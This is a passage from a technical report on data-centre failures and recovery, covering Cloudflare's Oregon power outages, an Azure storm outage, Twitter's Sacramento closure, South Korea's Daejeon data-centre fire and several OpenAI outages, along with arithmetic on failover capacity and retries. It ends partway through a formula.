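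| Power failure, 2 November 2023 | On | Off | Off |

Kafka and ClickHouse were running in every test. When engineers switched off the cluster's machines in PDX-04, the copies elsewhere took over and kept using Kafka and ClickHouse across the network. The tests showed only that Cloudflare could lose the machines its engineers had already made redundant, although they seemed to show that it could lose the whole building.

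Cloudflare could have switched off just the two systems to see what failed, much as Google did with Chubby, but nobody there had understood how much relied on them. Disconnecting the whole building was the only site test that could have revealed the problem without someone first suspecting those systems. Prince does not explain why the company had never done this. A likely reason is that PDX-04 also hosted the products outside the cluster, and a full test would have taken those down for paying customers.

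### The order of recovery

Cloudflare spent nearly two of the six hours waiting for power to return to the building. This was reasonable at first, because Flexential had the generators running again about an hour after the failure. Then Flexential tried to restore Cloudflare's circuits and found that the circuit breakers were faulty. More breakers had failed than it had spares to replace, and it could not say when it would restore power. (Cloudflare never learned whether the ground fault had broken them or they had been bad for some time. A faulty breaker can go unnoticed until someone switches it off and on.) At 13:40 Cloudflare decided to fail over to its disaster recovery sites in Europe.

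The first services started there three minutes later, and a rush of retried requests overwhelmed them. Cloudflare limited the rate of requests, and the services it had moved were stable by 17:57. Some networking products still needed engineers to configure them by hand. Others, including uploads to Stream, Cloudflare's video service, did not start properly in Europe. These were mostly newer products for which Cloudflare had never fully set up and tested a recovery procedure.

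PDX-04 had reliable power again at 22:48. Prince delayed full recovery by a night so that most of his staff could rest, because they had worked all day on the emergency and might have made things worse if they had continued.

The building had probably lost and regained power several times, so nobody could trust the state of any machine, and Cloudflare did a cold start, rebuilding everything from the beginning. Engineers started the network equipment, then spent three hours rebuilding the servers that manage the configuration of all the others. The thousands of remaining servers could not be rebuilt until this was done, and each took between ten minutes and two hours. Engineers worked on many at once, but some services could not start until others were running. The last service was restored at 04:25 on 4 November, about 41 hours after the outage began.

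Cloudflare had decided to let logs wait, but some were lost rather than delayed. Customers who had Cloudflare send them raw logs received none for most of the outage and never got the missing ones. Some analytics data also had permanent gaps because Cloudflare kept no second copy of it in Europe. An AI company that lost logs this way could lose records it needs to investigate misuse of its model.

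### Code Orange

Cloudflare responded with an emergency programme it called Code Orange, after a practice it had heard of at Google. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman (2024) describe the programme in *Major data center power failure (again)*. Hartman, who ran technical operations, could assign any engineer in the company to the work he judged most urgent. A hacking incident took priority over the programme for a time.

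The largest task was to make every configuration database fail over automatically to another site, and to install enough spare machines to carry the load if a building failed. Cloudflare then tested database failover every week. It gave other teams availability targets and a choice of ways to meet them. The Stream team arranged to hand its work to Amsterdam. The Zero Trust team, whose products control access to companies' internal systems, moved most of their functions out of Oregon and into Cloudflare's worldwide network.

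Prince had also promised rules for new products. Before general release, a product would need a tested recovery plan and could have no software dependency on a single building. If it relied on the core data centres, it would also have to use the high-availability cluster. The rules address how the problem arose, since teams had been free to launch products first and add redundancy later.

In February 2024, Cloudflare ran a "cut test" in which services had to fail over on their own. The test exposed a flaw in the new log delivery system in Oregon. Customers did not notice because a second installation in Amsterdam took over. Engineers fixed the flaw before the next real failure.

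### The second power failure

On 26 March 2024 at 14:58 UTC, Cloudflare's equipment in the same building, which Cloudflare now called PDX01, lost all power. The fault was in four switchboards between the servers and the utility supply, generators and batteries, which were all working. Flexential told Cloudflare that the breakers in these switchboards would trip at too low a current for the equipment they served. Both the main and backup supplies ran through these breakers, and when one or more tripped, the others tripped too. Data Center Dynamics (2024) notes that Flexential never publicly mentioned the outage, so this explanation too comes through Cloudflare.

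Nobody at Cloudflare knew how long the settings had been wrong. Engineers normally choose them before customers install equipment, so they may also have been wrong during the first outage. In November, Prince had promised a thorough audit of the core data centres. Either the audit had not covered these switchboards by March or it had missed the settings.

Customers could log in and change their settings again after seven minutes, before anyone at Cloudflare had intervened. More than 100 databases had moved to other buildings automatically. The times below refer to customers' ability to manage each service, except in the last three rows.

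| Service | November 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard and API | About 6 hours | 7 minutes |
| Zero Trust | At least 6 hours | Minutes at most |
| Stream | At least 6 hours, and longer for new uploads | Minutes at most |
| Workers (customers' programs), load balancing, encryption certificates | At least 6 hours | Minutes at most |
| Log delivery | Down for most of 41 hours, some logs lost | Continued from Oregon |
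| Analytics | About 41 hours until fully restored | Restored later the same day |
| Cold start of the building | About 30 hours, or 72 by Cloudflare's later figure | About 10 hours |

Prince and colleagues later put the 2023 cold start at roughly 72 hours, but by the times Prince originally gave, about 30 hours passed between the return of reliable power and full service, including the overnight rest. The 72-hour figure may include work on machines that customers were not waiting for. The 2024 restart was between three and seven times as fast, depending on which figure is right.

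Analytics failed again because it still depended on the building. Cloudflare had started building replacement capacity straight after the first outage, but the system was too large to finish in five months. Customers use Analytics to see whether they are under attack and what their firewall is blocking, so for part of the day they could change their defences but not see the effect. A few other services, which Prince and colleagues do not name, needed engineers' help to recover.

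### How much the comparison can prove

Two outages are not enough to show that Code Orange caused the drop from six hours to seven minutes. The failures were different: in 2023 the power failed in stages and its partial return encouraged Cloudflare to wait, whereas in 2024 Cloudflare soon knew for certain that everything was off. Its staff had also been through the same kind of emergency before. Prince and colleagues describe the database failover as the result of more than a year's work, so some of that work must predate the first outage. Cloudflare would probably have done better in March 2024 even without Code Orange, though nobody can say by how much.

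The details do support a narrower claim, that the new redundancy helped the rebuilt services recover faster. The dashboard came back while Cloudflare's servers in the building were still down, so a quicker electrical repair cannot explain its recovery. Analytics is a rough control because it went through the same power failure without the new redundancy. It stayed down for hours, while the rebuilt services returned in minutes. But analytics also recovered faster than in 2023, although it still depended on the same building, so some of the improvement must have had other causes, perhaps the faster cold start or an easier electrical repair.

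Log delivery shows the clearest link between testing and later performance. The February test found a specific flaw, engineers repaired it, and the same system then worked in a real power failure. A series of such tests at different times of day, with published results, would be better evidence than a third power failure, but it would still apply only to the loss of a building. Spare data centres did not help in November 2025, when a faulty file crashed Cloudflare's proxies around the world.

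### Azure in 2026: power returns long before storage

Microsoft's Azure cloud has a similar arrangement in its West US 2 region, which has three availability zones, groups of data centres designed to fail separately. On 29 May 2026, lightning cut the utility supply to buildings in all three. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) states in a preliminary review that the generators took over, but parts of the cooling system shut themselves down for protection and needed manual work to restart. As temperatures rose, servers switched themselves off in at least one data centre in every zone.

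In an earlier live update, Azure gave a different cause, blaming generators that had failed to synchronise. The update is preserved on Pingoru, a website that collects companies' status reports. Microsoft's review does not repeat this explanation. Accounts written during an outage, like Cloudflare's guesses about Flexential, can be wrong about the basic cause.

Temperatures were back to normal by 06:00 UTC, about an hour and a half after customers first noticed trouble. Half of the affected virtual machines had recovered by 06:15 and about 95 percent by noon. Storage took far longer because engineers had to check by hand, in sequence, that the data on each affected system was intact before returning it to service. Most services were back by 20:18, and the last two, which process customers' logs and performance data, were back by 02:30 the next day. The incident lasted 22 hours.

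An AI company would face this delay mainly with its conversation database. Model weights do not change while a model is serving users, so engineers can compare them with a known good copy or load them again. Conversations change every second, and the latest ones may exist only on the disks that lost power.

Storage had delayed another Azure recovery in February, after a power failure in a different region, West US. The generators started, but a control system failed to connect them, and the batteries ran out within minutes. Power was fully back by 11:29 UTC, but storage did not recover until 19:05. Microsoft found that many storage machines had to download essential files while starting up, and that these downloads were delayed or timed out. Machines stuck at that point could not be repaired automatically, and a drain would not have revealed the problem.

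Microsoft's AI services can also get stuck while restarting. In September 2026, machines that support Azure's OpenAI service in Sweden could not open new connections after a surge in traffic. Microsoft explains that the system kept restarting them because their automatic health check required a connection to a database. The database was healthy. Engineers took more than five hours to remove that requirement, and service recovered within 20 minutes after they did.

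The May storm also affected Azure Site Recovery, which customers use to copy their systems to another region and start them there in an emergency. Microsoft lists the service as affected but does not say which functions failed, so customers may still have been able to start their copies elsewhere. Customers can check in advance whether a failover would work without the home region by trying one with every connection to that region blocked.

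## Twitter in Sacramento and South Korea's government data centre: two relocations that went wrong

Anything engineers forget to copy from a data centre normally survives a power cut, but it may be lost in a relocation. In December 2022, Twitter (now X) closed one of its three main data centres and learned afterwards how many of its programs still depended on it. In September 2025, South Korea's government was moving only the batteries in one of its data centres when a battery caught fire, and most of the systems in the building had nowhere else to run.

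### Why Twitter wanted to leave Sacramento

Twitter ran its service mainly from data centres in Sacramento, Portland and Atlanta. Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022 left it with $12.5 billion of debt, and he soon ordered $1 billion of cuts to infrastructure spending (GlobeSt, 2022). The Sacramento site, owned by the Japanese company NTT, was costing Twitter over $100 million, according to Business Insider, drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk.

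The company was also losing the people who knew its systems. Musk dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees, and more than a thousand others resigned. Data Center Dynamics reported in December that the "core services" team had shrunk from more than 100 people to four. Many of the staff who worked to prevent outages at busy times had also left.

Twitter had some recent evidence that it could manage without Sacramento. On 5 September, when the temperature there reached 116°F (47°C), every machine at the site shut down. Twitter kept running from Portland and Atlanta, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter's data center knocked out by extreme heat in California* (2022). Data Center Dynamics later wrote that the failure had caused an outage, which a Twitter spokesperson had denied. Carrie Fernandez, a vice president of engineering, warned colleagues that if Twitter lost another site, it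 might be unable to serve all its users.

Few companies would deliberately run such a harsh test. But Sacramento came back online, so the test could have missed many dependencies. A monthly job might not have been due that day, and a tool that only engineers used could have failed and recovered before anyone investigated.

### Three days in December

On 22 December, two infrastructure managers met Musk to discuss moving the servers to Portland. Twitter's managers wanted time to plan the move, but Musk decided to start at once. Woo and Holmes, in *Musk's Server Cuts at Twitter Could Inspire Other CEOs*, date the disconnection to Christmas Eve. Futurism's *Elon Musk Frantically Moved Twitter Servers Himself, Eventually Realized His Mistake* describes a crew of Musk, his cousins, some Tesla and SpaceX employees and a moving company. Musk crawled under the floor and opened an electrical cabinet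 with a penknife to unplug a server. The crew removed more than 700 servers in three days, a small part of those in the building.

They did not wipe personal data from the machines first. Nine months later, the US Justice Department raised the move in court on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission, whose 2022 order required the company to run a data security programme. Former employees had testified about "a hasty transport of unencrypted company servers" in breach of the company's policies, according to the filing, which Techdirt's *DOJ To Court* quotes. The description of the servers' contents is redacted in the public version. These are one side's claims in a legal dispute, and neither Techdirt nor Futurism reports that anyone stole data. In June 2026 Musk was again trying to escape the order, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk tries again to escape FTC audits of X data handling*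 (2026).

Wiping the disks, as the policy required, could have erased the only copy of some data, because Twitter did not yet know whether everything on them existed elsewhere. Encryption prevents a thief without the key from reading the disks and keeps the data available if someone needs it later.

### 70,000 references to one site

Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that he had thought the data centres were redundant, but "a lot of things were hard-coded" to Sacramento. He called the shutdown "quite catastrophic" and said Twitter lost many functions and rushed to restore them (Gordon, 2023, *Elon Musk reveals the 'biggest crisis' he's faced in his 6 months*). He later told Isaacson that nobody had warned him of "70,000 hard-coded references to Sacramento", and that some things were still broken because of them.

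A hard-coded reference is a fixed name or address that a programmer has written into a program or its settings. For example, a program that needs a user's profile can look up the profile database in a directory, which returns the address of whichever copy is in use. Alternatively, the programmer can write the address of the Sacramento copy into the program. Both methods work equally well while the Sacramento data centre is running.

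Even if the database has been copied correctly to Portland, the second program keeps sending requests to a machine in Sacramento that no longer responds. Somebody has to find the reference to that machine and change it.

Changing 70,000 references at one minute each would take one engineer about 29 weeks of full-time work. A script could replace most of them much faster, but some should stay as they are, such as a record of which disks came from Sacramento. Others are hard to find with a search because the program assembles the site's name from parts or uses a numerical address. The figure of 70,000 is Musk's own, and it may include lines in programs that nobody ran any more.

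Musk may not have heard about the references, but Gerard Taylor, a former employee, had publicly warned about them before the move. Taylor wondered how many "aurora files" were hard-coded to use only SMF1, Twitter's name for the Sacramento site, and predicted at least one outage. Aurora was the software that assigned Twitter's programs to machines, so a program whose file named only SMF1 could not run at another site.

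### The savings, and the faults people blamed on the move

In 2023 X's engineers publicly defended the closure. According to Data Center Dynamics, they had moved 5,200 racks and 148,000 servers, freed 48 megawatts of capacity and, by their account, saved $100 million a year. Tesla, another of Musk's companies, leased the Sacramento site that June. The worst disruption lasted about two months, while the saving, if it is real, continues every year.

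Nobody outside X can check the $100 million figure, though. It is about as large as the reported cost of the whole site, yet X installed the equipment in other data centres, where it still needs space and power. Either X was already paying for that space and power, or the figure excludes their cost. X also said it had begun automated failover tests at peak traffic, which would have been most useful before the closure.

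People have blamed the move for several later faults, but the evidence is very uneven. The main sources are Gordon, Futurism's summary of Isaacson, and SiliconANGLE's *Twitter reportedly closes Sacramento data center as part of cost-cutting initiative* (2022).

| Fault | Reason to blame the closure | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of several hours, late December 2022 | It came days after the disconnection, and three people who knew the systems thought Sacramento could have softened it | Something else may have started it |
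| Two months of instability | Isaacson's account, supported by Musk's | Twitter had lost much of its staff and was cutting other infrastructure |
| Users unable to send messages, February 2023 | Timing only | An employee had reportedly deleted files that set posting limits |
| Broken links, March 2023 | Timing only | Twitter blamed an internal change |
| Ron DeSantis's campaign launch on Twitter's live audio feature, May 2023 | Isaacson's account | It came five months after the move, well outside the two months of instability |

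Musk's own admission is the best evidence that the closure did serious damage, since he ordered it and had good reason to play the damage down. His remarks do not show which later faults the closure caused. A team of four may take much longer than a team of 100 to repair a broken reference, so the layoffs and the closure probably made each other's effects worse.

### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs computers for the country's ministries. It kept lithium-ion backup batteries in a fifth-floor server room at its Daejeon centre. A burning battery could destroy the servers, so the agency decided to move the batteries to the basement. On 26 September 2025, one of them caught fire while workers were disconnecting it.

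State auditors later found that the contractor had passed the job through another company to two unlicensed firms, according to *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (The Korea Times, 2026). *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* (김), a Korean report on the audit, adds that the workers had switched off only one of eight circuit breakers. A year earlier, the agency had written instructions for a battery fire, which included cutting power to the server room. It never distributed them, and the only copy was on one official's computer. During the fire, nobody cut the power properly.

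The fire destroyed 96 systems. The government shut down the others as a precaution because the temperature and humidity controls had failed, according to Sakshi Post's *South Korea*, which carried reports from the Yonhap news agency. An official account from the national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), gives a total of 709 systems and says full recovery took 95 days.

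Ministers had first expected the recovery to take about two weeks, then at least four. By 15 October, almost three weeks after the fire, 309 systems were running. By 14 November, 693 were running in Daejeon, which left 16 to be restored at another government data centre in Daegu. The government had originally planned to rebuild all 96 destroyed systems in Daegu. It had also planned to restore the most important systems first, but the auditors found that at least 12 of the 58 in the top class took three weeks or more.

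The official count of affected systems also rose during the recovery, and was still 647 on 6 October. By the 15th it was 709, according to Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*. For at least ten days, the government was probably restoring the data centre without a complete list of the systems that had been running there.

The outage also affected government work outside the data centre. A notice at a government office in Seoul told staff that their mobile entry passes would not work, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Sakshi Post reports that officials negotiating tariffs with the United States had to get written approval for their flights and hotels because the electronic approval system was down.

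Only 54 of the 709 systems had a separate recovery system, and staff used seven of these after the fire. With so few alternatives, the agency would have had to stop public services to empty the server room before the battery work. But a planned weekend stop would have been much shorter than 95 days.

### A file store with no second copy

The worst loss was G-Drive, an online file store for government staff, unrelated to Google. The fire destroyed all 858 terabytes of its data. Since 2018, the government had advised officials to save their work on G-Drive instead of on their own computers. Nearly 191,000 people had accounts, according to *South Korea* (2025), a blog's copy of a news report that cites the interior ministry.

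김 (2026) reports in *감사원 "국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공"* that the auditors found the agency had left G-Drive out of its backups because the data was very large and unstructured, meaning files such as documents and images that do not fit into the rows of a database. The national fire service permanently lost a large collection of data for the same reason.

Neither reason is very convincing. G-Drive contained about 4.5 gigabytes per user, and one copy of all the data would fit on 43 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. A proper backup needs more than disks, but a national government could have managed this amount of data. The advice to save everything on G-Drive made the loss worse, because many officials would otherwise have had copies on their own computers.

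According to the audit, 237 of the 690 backup installations for the centre's systems were in the same room as the originals, and in some cases the fire destroyed both. This is less reassuring than Tom's Hardware's report, soon after the fire, that the other 95 destroyed systems had backups. An inventory that recorded only whether a system had a backup would not have shown that the two were in the same room.

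The auditors put the total damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), compared with the agency's estimate of 59.7 billion. About 70 percent of the auditors' figure covers indirect losses such as missing work files, officials' lost working time and inconvenience to the public. These losses are hard to price, so the total is very rough.

The government now plans to run its 76 most important systems at two sites each so that it can restore them within an hour, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. By mid-2027 it also aims to copy 121 of Daejeon's systems in real time to a centre in Gongju. The Daejeon centre is due to close in 2030, which sets a deadline for this work, as 김 reports in *윤호중 행안부 장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…2028년까지 97개 시스템 재해복구체계 구축*. The police are much further behind. In October 2026, 20 of their 25 important systems still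 had no separate recovery system, and some were due to get one "when the budget is secured", according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] '국정자원 화재 잊었나'...경찰 25개 정보시스템 중 20개 재해복구 미구축*.

### Which checks would have found the problems

Three checks could have exposed most of these problems before anyone moved any equipment.

| Check | Twitter in Sacramento | Government systems in Daejeon |
|---|---|---|
| Trial drain, with the site's network then blocked | Programs that still called Sacramento | Most systems had nowhere else to run |
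| Restore test, using only backups kept outside the building | Any data that existed only in Sacramento | G-Drive had no backup, and others had theirs in the same room |
| Inventory | References to the site in code and settings | The missing 62 systems, and where each backup was |

Twitter most needed the trial drain. It could have blocked all traffic to and from Sacramento while the servers were still in place, recorded what failed and reconnected the site if the damage was serious. The block would have had to last several weeks to catch jobs that run once a month. Fernandez's warning suggests that the other two sites had little spare capacity, so Twitter might have needed to add some first.

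Trying to restore a single file would have revealed the gap in G-Drive's backups in minutes, without interrupting anyone's work. A trial drain would have been a poor way to find it, because the files would have survived and engineers could have blamed the outage on the lack of a second site.

An inventory is the easiest check because it doesn't require shutting anything down. At Twitter, a text search for the Sacramento site's name would have shown at least the scale of the problem. But an inventory helps only if somebody acts on it. In South Korea, the staff who left G-Drive out of the backups knew it wasn't protected, but the people saving their work there may well have assumed it was backed up.

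### What an AI service has to carry with it

An AI company that moves a chat service faces the same problems with databases and site addresses. It also has three kinds of data that need particular care.

The first is users' conversations. The text is usually in a database, while uploaded files and generated images are often in a separate bulk store, the kind of data the Korean agency didn't back up. If the company copies only the database, old conversations will refer to files that are gone. Links saved in conversations can also contain the old site's address, a hard-coded reference that a search of the company's code will not find. And if a user deletes a conversation during the move, the company has to delete both copies.

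Search indexes are harder to move than they look. To search documents by meaning, a service uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The service turns the user's question *q* into a vector as well, and compares it with the vector for each document *d*:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

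The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This works only if both vectors come from the same model or from models designed to be compatible. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and a new model produces the same vectors as the old one, all rotated by 90 degrees. The new model would search well on its own, because the rotation does not change the angles between its vectors. But if the service compared questions encoded by the new model with documents indexed by the old one, a perfect match would score 0 instead of 1, and the search would still return results, but the wrong ones.

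The company therefore has to take the old embedding model along or rebuild the index. At 1,000 passages a second, rebuilding an index of a billion passages takes about twelve days and requires the original text. If a supplier owns the embedding model, the company should check that it can use the model from the new site before the old site closes.

Model weights are fixed files, so they are easier to copy, and engineers can verify each copy with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The difficulty is keeping the weights secret, since anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safety filters. Moving weights the way Twitter moved its servers would be reckless unless the disks were encrypted.

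Encrypted weights depend on the service that releases their keys. If that service runs only at the old site, the new site cannot decrypt even a perfect copy. A restore test with the old site's network blocked would reveal this problem. If the new site has different chips, engineers must also check that the model gives equally good answers on them. It is safe to erase the old disks only after the new site has passed a cold start without any help from the old one.

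## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: a blocked rollback and failovers that needed people

Twitter's own engineers could repair the programs that broke after its move, but OpenAI rents servers and databases from cloud providers, so some of its repairs need another company's staff. ChatGPT had two long outages in December 2024. On the 11th, engineers identified the faulty program within minutes but could not reach the software they needed to remove it. On the 26th, OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions but could not switch to them without its provider's help.

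### The monitoring tool that blocked its own removal

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, or groups of machines. Software called Kubernetes decides which programs run on each cluster's machines. It takes instructions through its API servers, which are part of the control plane and are separate from the API that OpenAI sells to customers. OpenAI traces the outage of 11 December to a new telemetry service that collects detailed measurements of these control planes. The company was installing the service to make its systems more reliable.

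Every machine that ran the new program sent the API servers resource-intensive requests, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If that work grew in proportion to the cluster's size, a cluster ten times as large would put a hundred times the load on its control plane, because ten times as many machines would each send requests that took ten times the work. This explains why the program had run without trouble the day before in a staging cluster, which engineers use to try out changes. The engineers had also checked whether the program would take too much processor time or memory from live services, but they had not checked the load on the API servers.

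| Time (PST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 pm | Engineers merge the change, which starts an automatic rollout |
| 2:51 pm | The rollout reaches the first clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers begin to see errors, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 pm | The rollout reaches the last clusters |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers begin moving traffic away from affected clusters |
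| 3:40 pm | The effect on customers peaks |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 5:36 pm | Most of the API is working again |
| 5:45 pm | Most of ChatGPT is working again |
| 7:01 pm | ChatGPT and Sora recover fully |
| 7:38 pm | The last cluster recovers |

Customers noticed nothing for the first 25 minutes of the rollout. (OpenAI's text gives 3:12 as the deployment time, but its timeline shows the deployment under way from 2:51.) OpenAI had designed its data plane to run without the control plane, and it mostly could. But the services in a cluster find each other through DNS, and Kubernetes cannot answer DNS queries without its control plane. The services therefore had only the addresses each machine had cached.

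The software that supervised the rollout monitored the health of services but monitored the clusters themselves too little. The services looked healthy while they could use cached DNS addresses, so the rollout continued. When the cached addresses expired, the machines had to query the DNS servers again, which made the fault worse by adding to the load on the control plane.

OpenAI does not explain why the rollout continued for four minutes after engineers found the cause. By then it had probably reached most of the clusters anyway.

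OpenAI had tools for detecting a bad release and rolling it back, and the detection worked. But to remove the telemetry service, engineers had to send an instruction through the API servers it had overloaded. The fault they were trying to repair had locked them out, as had happened to Facebook's engineers in 2021. They could still change the machines and the network around the control plane, so they tried three repairs at once.

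One group of engineers shrank the clusters so that fewer machines sent requests. By the arithmetic above, halving a cluster would cut the load to about a quarter. Others blocked network access to the Kubernetes administration interface, which stopped new resource-intensive requests and gave the API servers time to recover. Engineers also gave the API servers more computing power so that they could work through the waiting requests and accept the instruction to remove the program. OpenAI credits the combination and does not say which repair helped most, so other operators cannot tell which one to prepare first.

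Even after engineers regained control, some clusters stayed slow because many services were simultaneously downloading the files they needed. Engineers had to intervene by hand in those clusters too.

OpenAI promised five changes:

1. Infrastructure changes would go out in phases, with monitoring of the clusters as well as the services.
2. Engineers would test whether the data plane could survive without the control plane, and would release bad changes on purpose to see whether their tools caught and reversed them.
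3. They would build "break-glass" access, an emergency route to the API servers that works under any load.
4. The data plane would depend less on the control plane, particularly for finding addresses.
5. Clusters would start faster, with better caching and limits on simultaneous downloads, and engineers would regularly practise replacing a whole cluster.

Emergency access would have shortened this outage most directly. Phased rollouts could have prevented most of it, but only with long enough pauses between phases. The cached addresses lasted about 20 minutes, so a rollout that waited five minutes after each phase would have reached several more groups of clusters before the first group visibly failed.

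Another lock-out followed six months later, on 9 June 2025. A routine daily update to the operating system of OpenAI's rented GPU servers restarted the program that manages their network connections. This conflicted with other networking software on the servers and deleted all their routes, so they lost contact with the network. OpenAI says recovery took longer because it had no emergency tool for reconnecting them. Engineers had to reinstall the system software on the affected machines. At the peak, about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests failed, and full recovery took more than 15 hours.

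OpenAI's December promise concerned emergency access to API servers, which would not have reconnected a GPU server without a network, so the June outage did not necessarily break it. Each kind of machine needs its own emergency route. After the June outage, OpenAI switched off automatic daily updates on its GPU servers, began checking its other machines for similar risks, and said it was planning regular disaster recovery drills.

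### Database copies that OpenAI could not use alone

On 26 December 2024, a power failure in a cloud provider's data centre took down databases and other services that OpenAI needed. According to OpenAI (2024), more than 90 percent of requests to ChatGPT, Sora's video creation and several APIs failed. The API for text completions kept working, possibly because it did not need the databases in that region. Most products recovered within about four and a half hours, but ChatGPT took seven hours and 40 minutes.

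OpenAI had replicated its databases around the world. But before a replica can take over, somebody has to make sure that the old primary has stopped accepting changes, or the two could accept conflicting ones. Somebody also has to promote the replica to primary and direct every application to it. Promoting it too early can lose data, because the latest changes may not have reached it before the power failed.

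The replicas protected the data but did not provide a quick failover, because at the time OpenAI needed the provider's staff to move its databases out of a whole region by hand. They moved some together, but the number and size of the databases slowed the work. Engineers looked for workarounds, and the service fully recovered only after the provider had restored the region.

OpenAI promised to add a software layer that it controlled between its applications and the cloud databases. The applications would connect to this layer, so engineers could redirect them all in one place. Twitter's programs could have used a similar directory instead of a fixed address in Sacramento. The layer would not promote a replica, so OpenAI might still need the provider to do that. Every request would also depend on the layer, so the layer itself would have to survive the loss of a region.

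OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes an outage on 21 November of an unstated year in which provider staff were also essential. Maintenance made both read replicas of a database fail. The service that checks the identity of users and of OpenAI's own programs relied on that database, so up to 75 percent of ChatGPT requests failed. Engineers could not revive either replica or start replacements in other regions. The outage ended after three and a half hours, when the provider helped them bring two new replicas into service in the original region.

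There is some evidence that failover later became easier. On 28 August 2025, about 69 percent of attempts to log in or sign up failed because a database cluster was slow. Engineers moved traffic away from the cluster and began a failover to a second region. They also extended the life of access tokens, the temporary passes that keep users logged in, so that fewer users needed the database. OpenAI (2025) reports that service returned in just over an hour, but does not mention whether the provider had to help or whether the new layer was in use. A slow database is also an easier problem than a region without power.

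OpenAI sometimes has to wait for a provider to fix an outage. During the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025, OpenAI's websites were unreliable for about three hours, until Cloudflare withdrew its faulty file. OpenAI (2025) says that its phone apps and API were unaffected.

### Four outages in 2026

In April and July 2026, ChatGPT had four outages in which the models mostly kept working but another system that requests depended on failed. On 20 April, a temporary fault overloaded the login system that authorises requests to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI (2026). The three July outages came within five days, and each began with maintenance by an outside provider. OpenAI (2026) attributes the 19 July outage to a missing database replica. On 21 July, unplanned database restarts blocked new logins, which OpenAI (2026) blames partly on the provider's faulty automation. On 23 July, network maintenance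 spread to equipment that the provider had not meant to touch, according to OpenAI (2026).

| Date | Trigger | Hidden dependency | Who had to act | Duration | Promised fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Temporary backend fault, cause not given | A login path with too little headroom | OpenAI's engineers | 1 hour 42 minutes | More headroom, better control of retries |
| 19 July | Provider's maintenance took a database replica offline | An identity service that could not manage without that replica | OpenAI's engineers moved traffic by hand, and the provider paused its maintenance | 57 minutes | Tests of losing a replica, better automatic failover |
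| 21 July | Unintended maintenance, then two database restarts | New logins needed that database | The provider, with OpenAI's engineers | 22 minutes, then 10 | Logins that work without the database, stricter rules for maintenance |
| 23 July | Network maintenance spread too far, then the provider's attack protection dropped traffic | The provider's links into and between regions | OpenAI moved traffic, and the provider reversed both of its own actions | 6 hours 42 minutes | More services in several regions, drills for losing a region |

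On 19 July, the existing failover software moved too little traffic out of the affected region. Engineers started moving the rest by hand 38 minutes into the outage, and service was back 19 minutes later. If the automatic failover had worked, the outage would probably have been less than half as long.

Moving traffic helped less on 23 July. Engineers began moving it after about an hour, but the fault also affected connections between regions, and a service that has moved to a healthy region may still depend on something in the old one. The first recovery came after more than three and a half hours, once the provider had reversed its change. Then the provider's automatic protection against DDoS attacks, in which many machines flood a service with traffic, began dropping genuine traffic in other regions. OpenAI does not say what triggered this protection, but the recovery may have, because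 moved traffic and repeated requests can look like an attack. OpenAI's engineers had to work with the provider to lift the protection and raise its network limits.

Image moderation, which checks images against OpenAI's rules, was among the functions that had errors on 23 July. OpenAI lists it with file downloads and attachments but does not say whether the failure let images through unchecked or blocked them. If it let them through, OpenAI might need to check them afterwards.

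OpenAI gave a clearer account of a fault on 2 June 2026 in Codex, its programming agent. The system that limits how many requests each customer can send relied on another component, and when that component failed, Codex refused valid requests with the error code for sending too many (OpenAI, 2026). Codex had failed closed, and engineers had to install a temporary workaround to let requests through. Letting a few customers exceed their limits for an hour would mainly have used extra computing power, so failing open might have been the better choice. That argument does not apply to image moderation, where failing open lets harmful images through.

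### How much spare capacity a failover needs

Suppose a service has R equal regions, and each uses a fraction u of its capacity. The total load is then R × u regions' worth of work. After one region fails, the other R − 1 can carry the load only if:

R × u ≤ R − 1, so u ≤ (R − 1) / R

The limit is 50 percent for two regions, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. The same formula applies to database replicas that can do each other's work. If there are two replicas, each can be at most half busy, or one could not handle the full load when the other fails. If there are fifty, each could be 98 percent busy, but if they are spread over many regions and traffic cannot move between regions, each region has to meet the limit for its own few replicas. On 19 July the remaining replicas could not carry the region's load, and too little of it moved to other regions.

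In practice, the limit is lower, because queues build up well before a machine is fully busy. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and requests that arrive at random, the average response time is proportional to 1 / (1 − u), where u is the fraction of time the server is busy. A server that is 67 percent busy takes three times as long to respond as an idle one, and one that is 90 percent busy takes ten times as long. If one of three regions can fail without pushing the other two above 80 percent, each can normally be no more than 0.8 × 2/3, or about 53 percent, busy.

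Keeping that much accelerator capacity idle is very expensive. But the shortages in April and on 19 July were in login and identity systems, which run on ordinary servers, so OpenAI could have bought spare capacity for much less. Each added replica, however, needs a constant stream of updates from the primary.

A change in a cache's hit rate can affect the load on a database much more than the loss of a region. If the cache answers 95 percent of requests, the database receives the other 5 percent. If the hit rate falls to 80 percent, the database receives 20 percent, four times as many requests from the same number of users. Failed database requests made OpenAI's caches less effective on 19 July. In April, engineers kept cached login data for longer, which reduced the load on the systems behind the cache.

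Retries add more load. Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, and a program makes at most k attempts. It always makes the first one, makes a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of attempts is:

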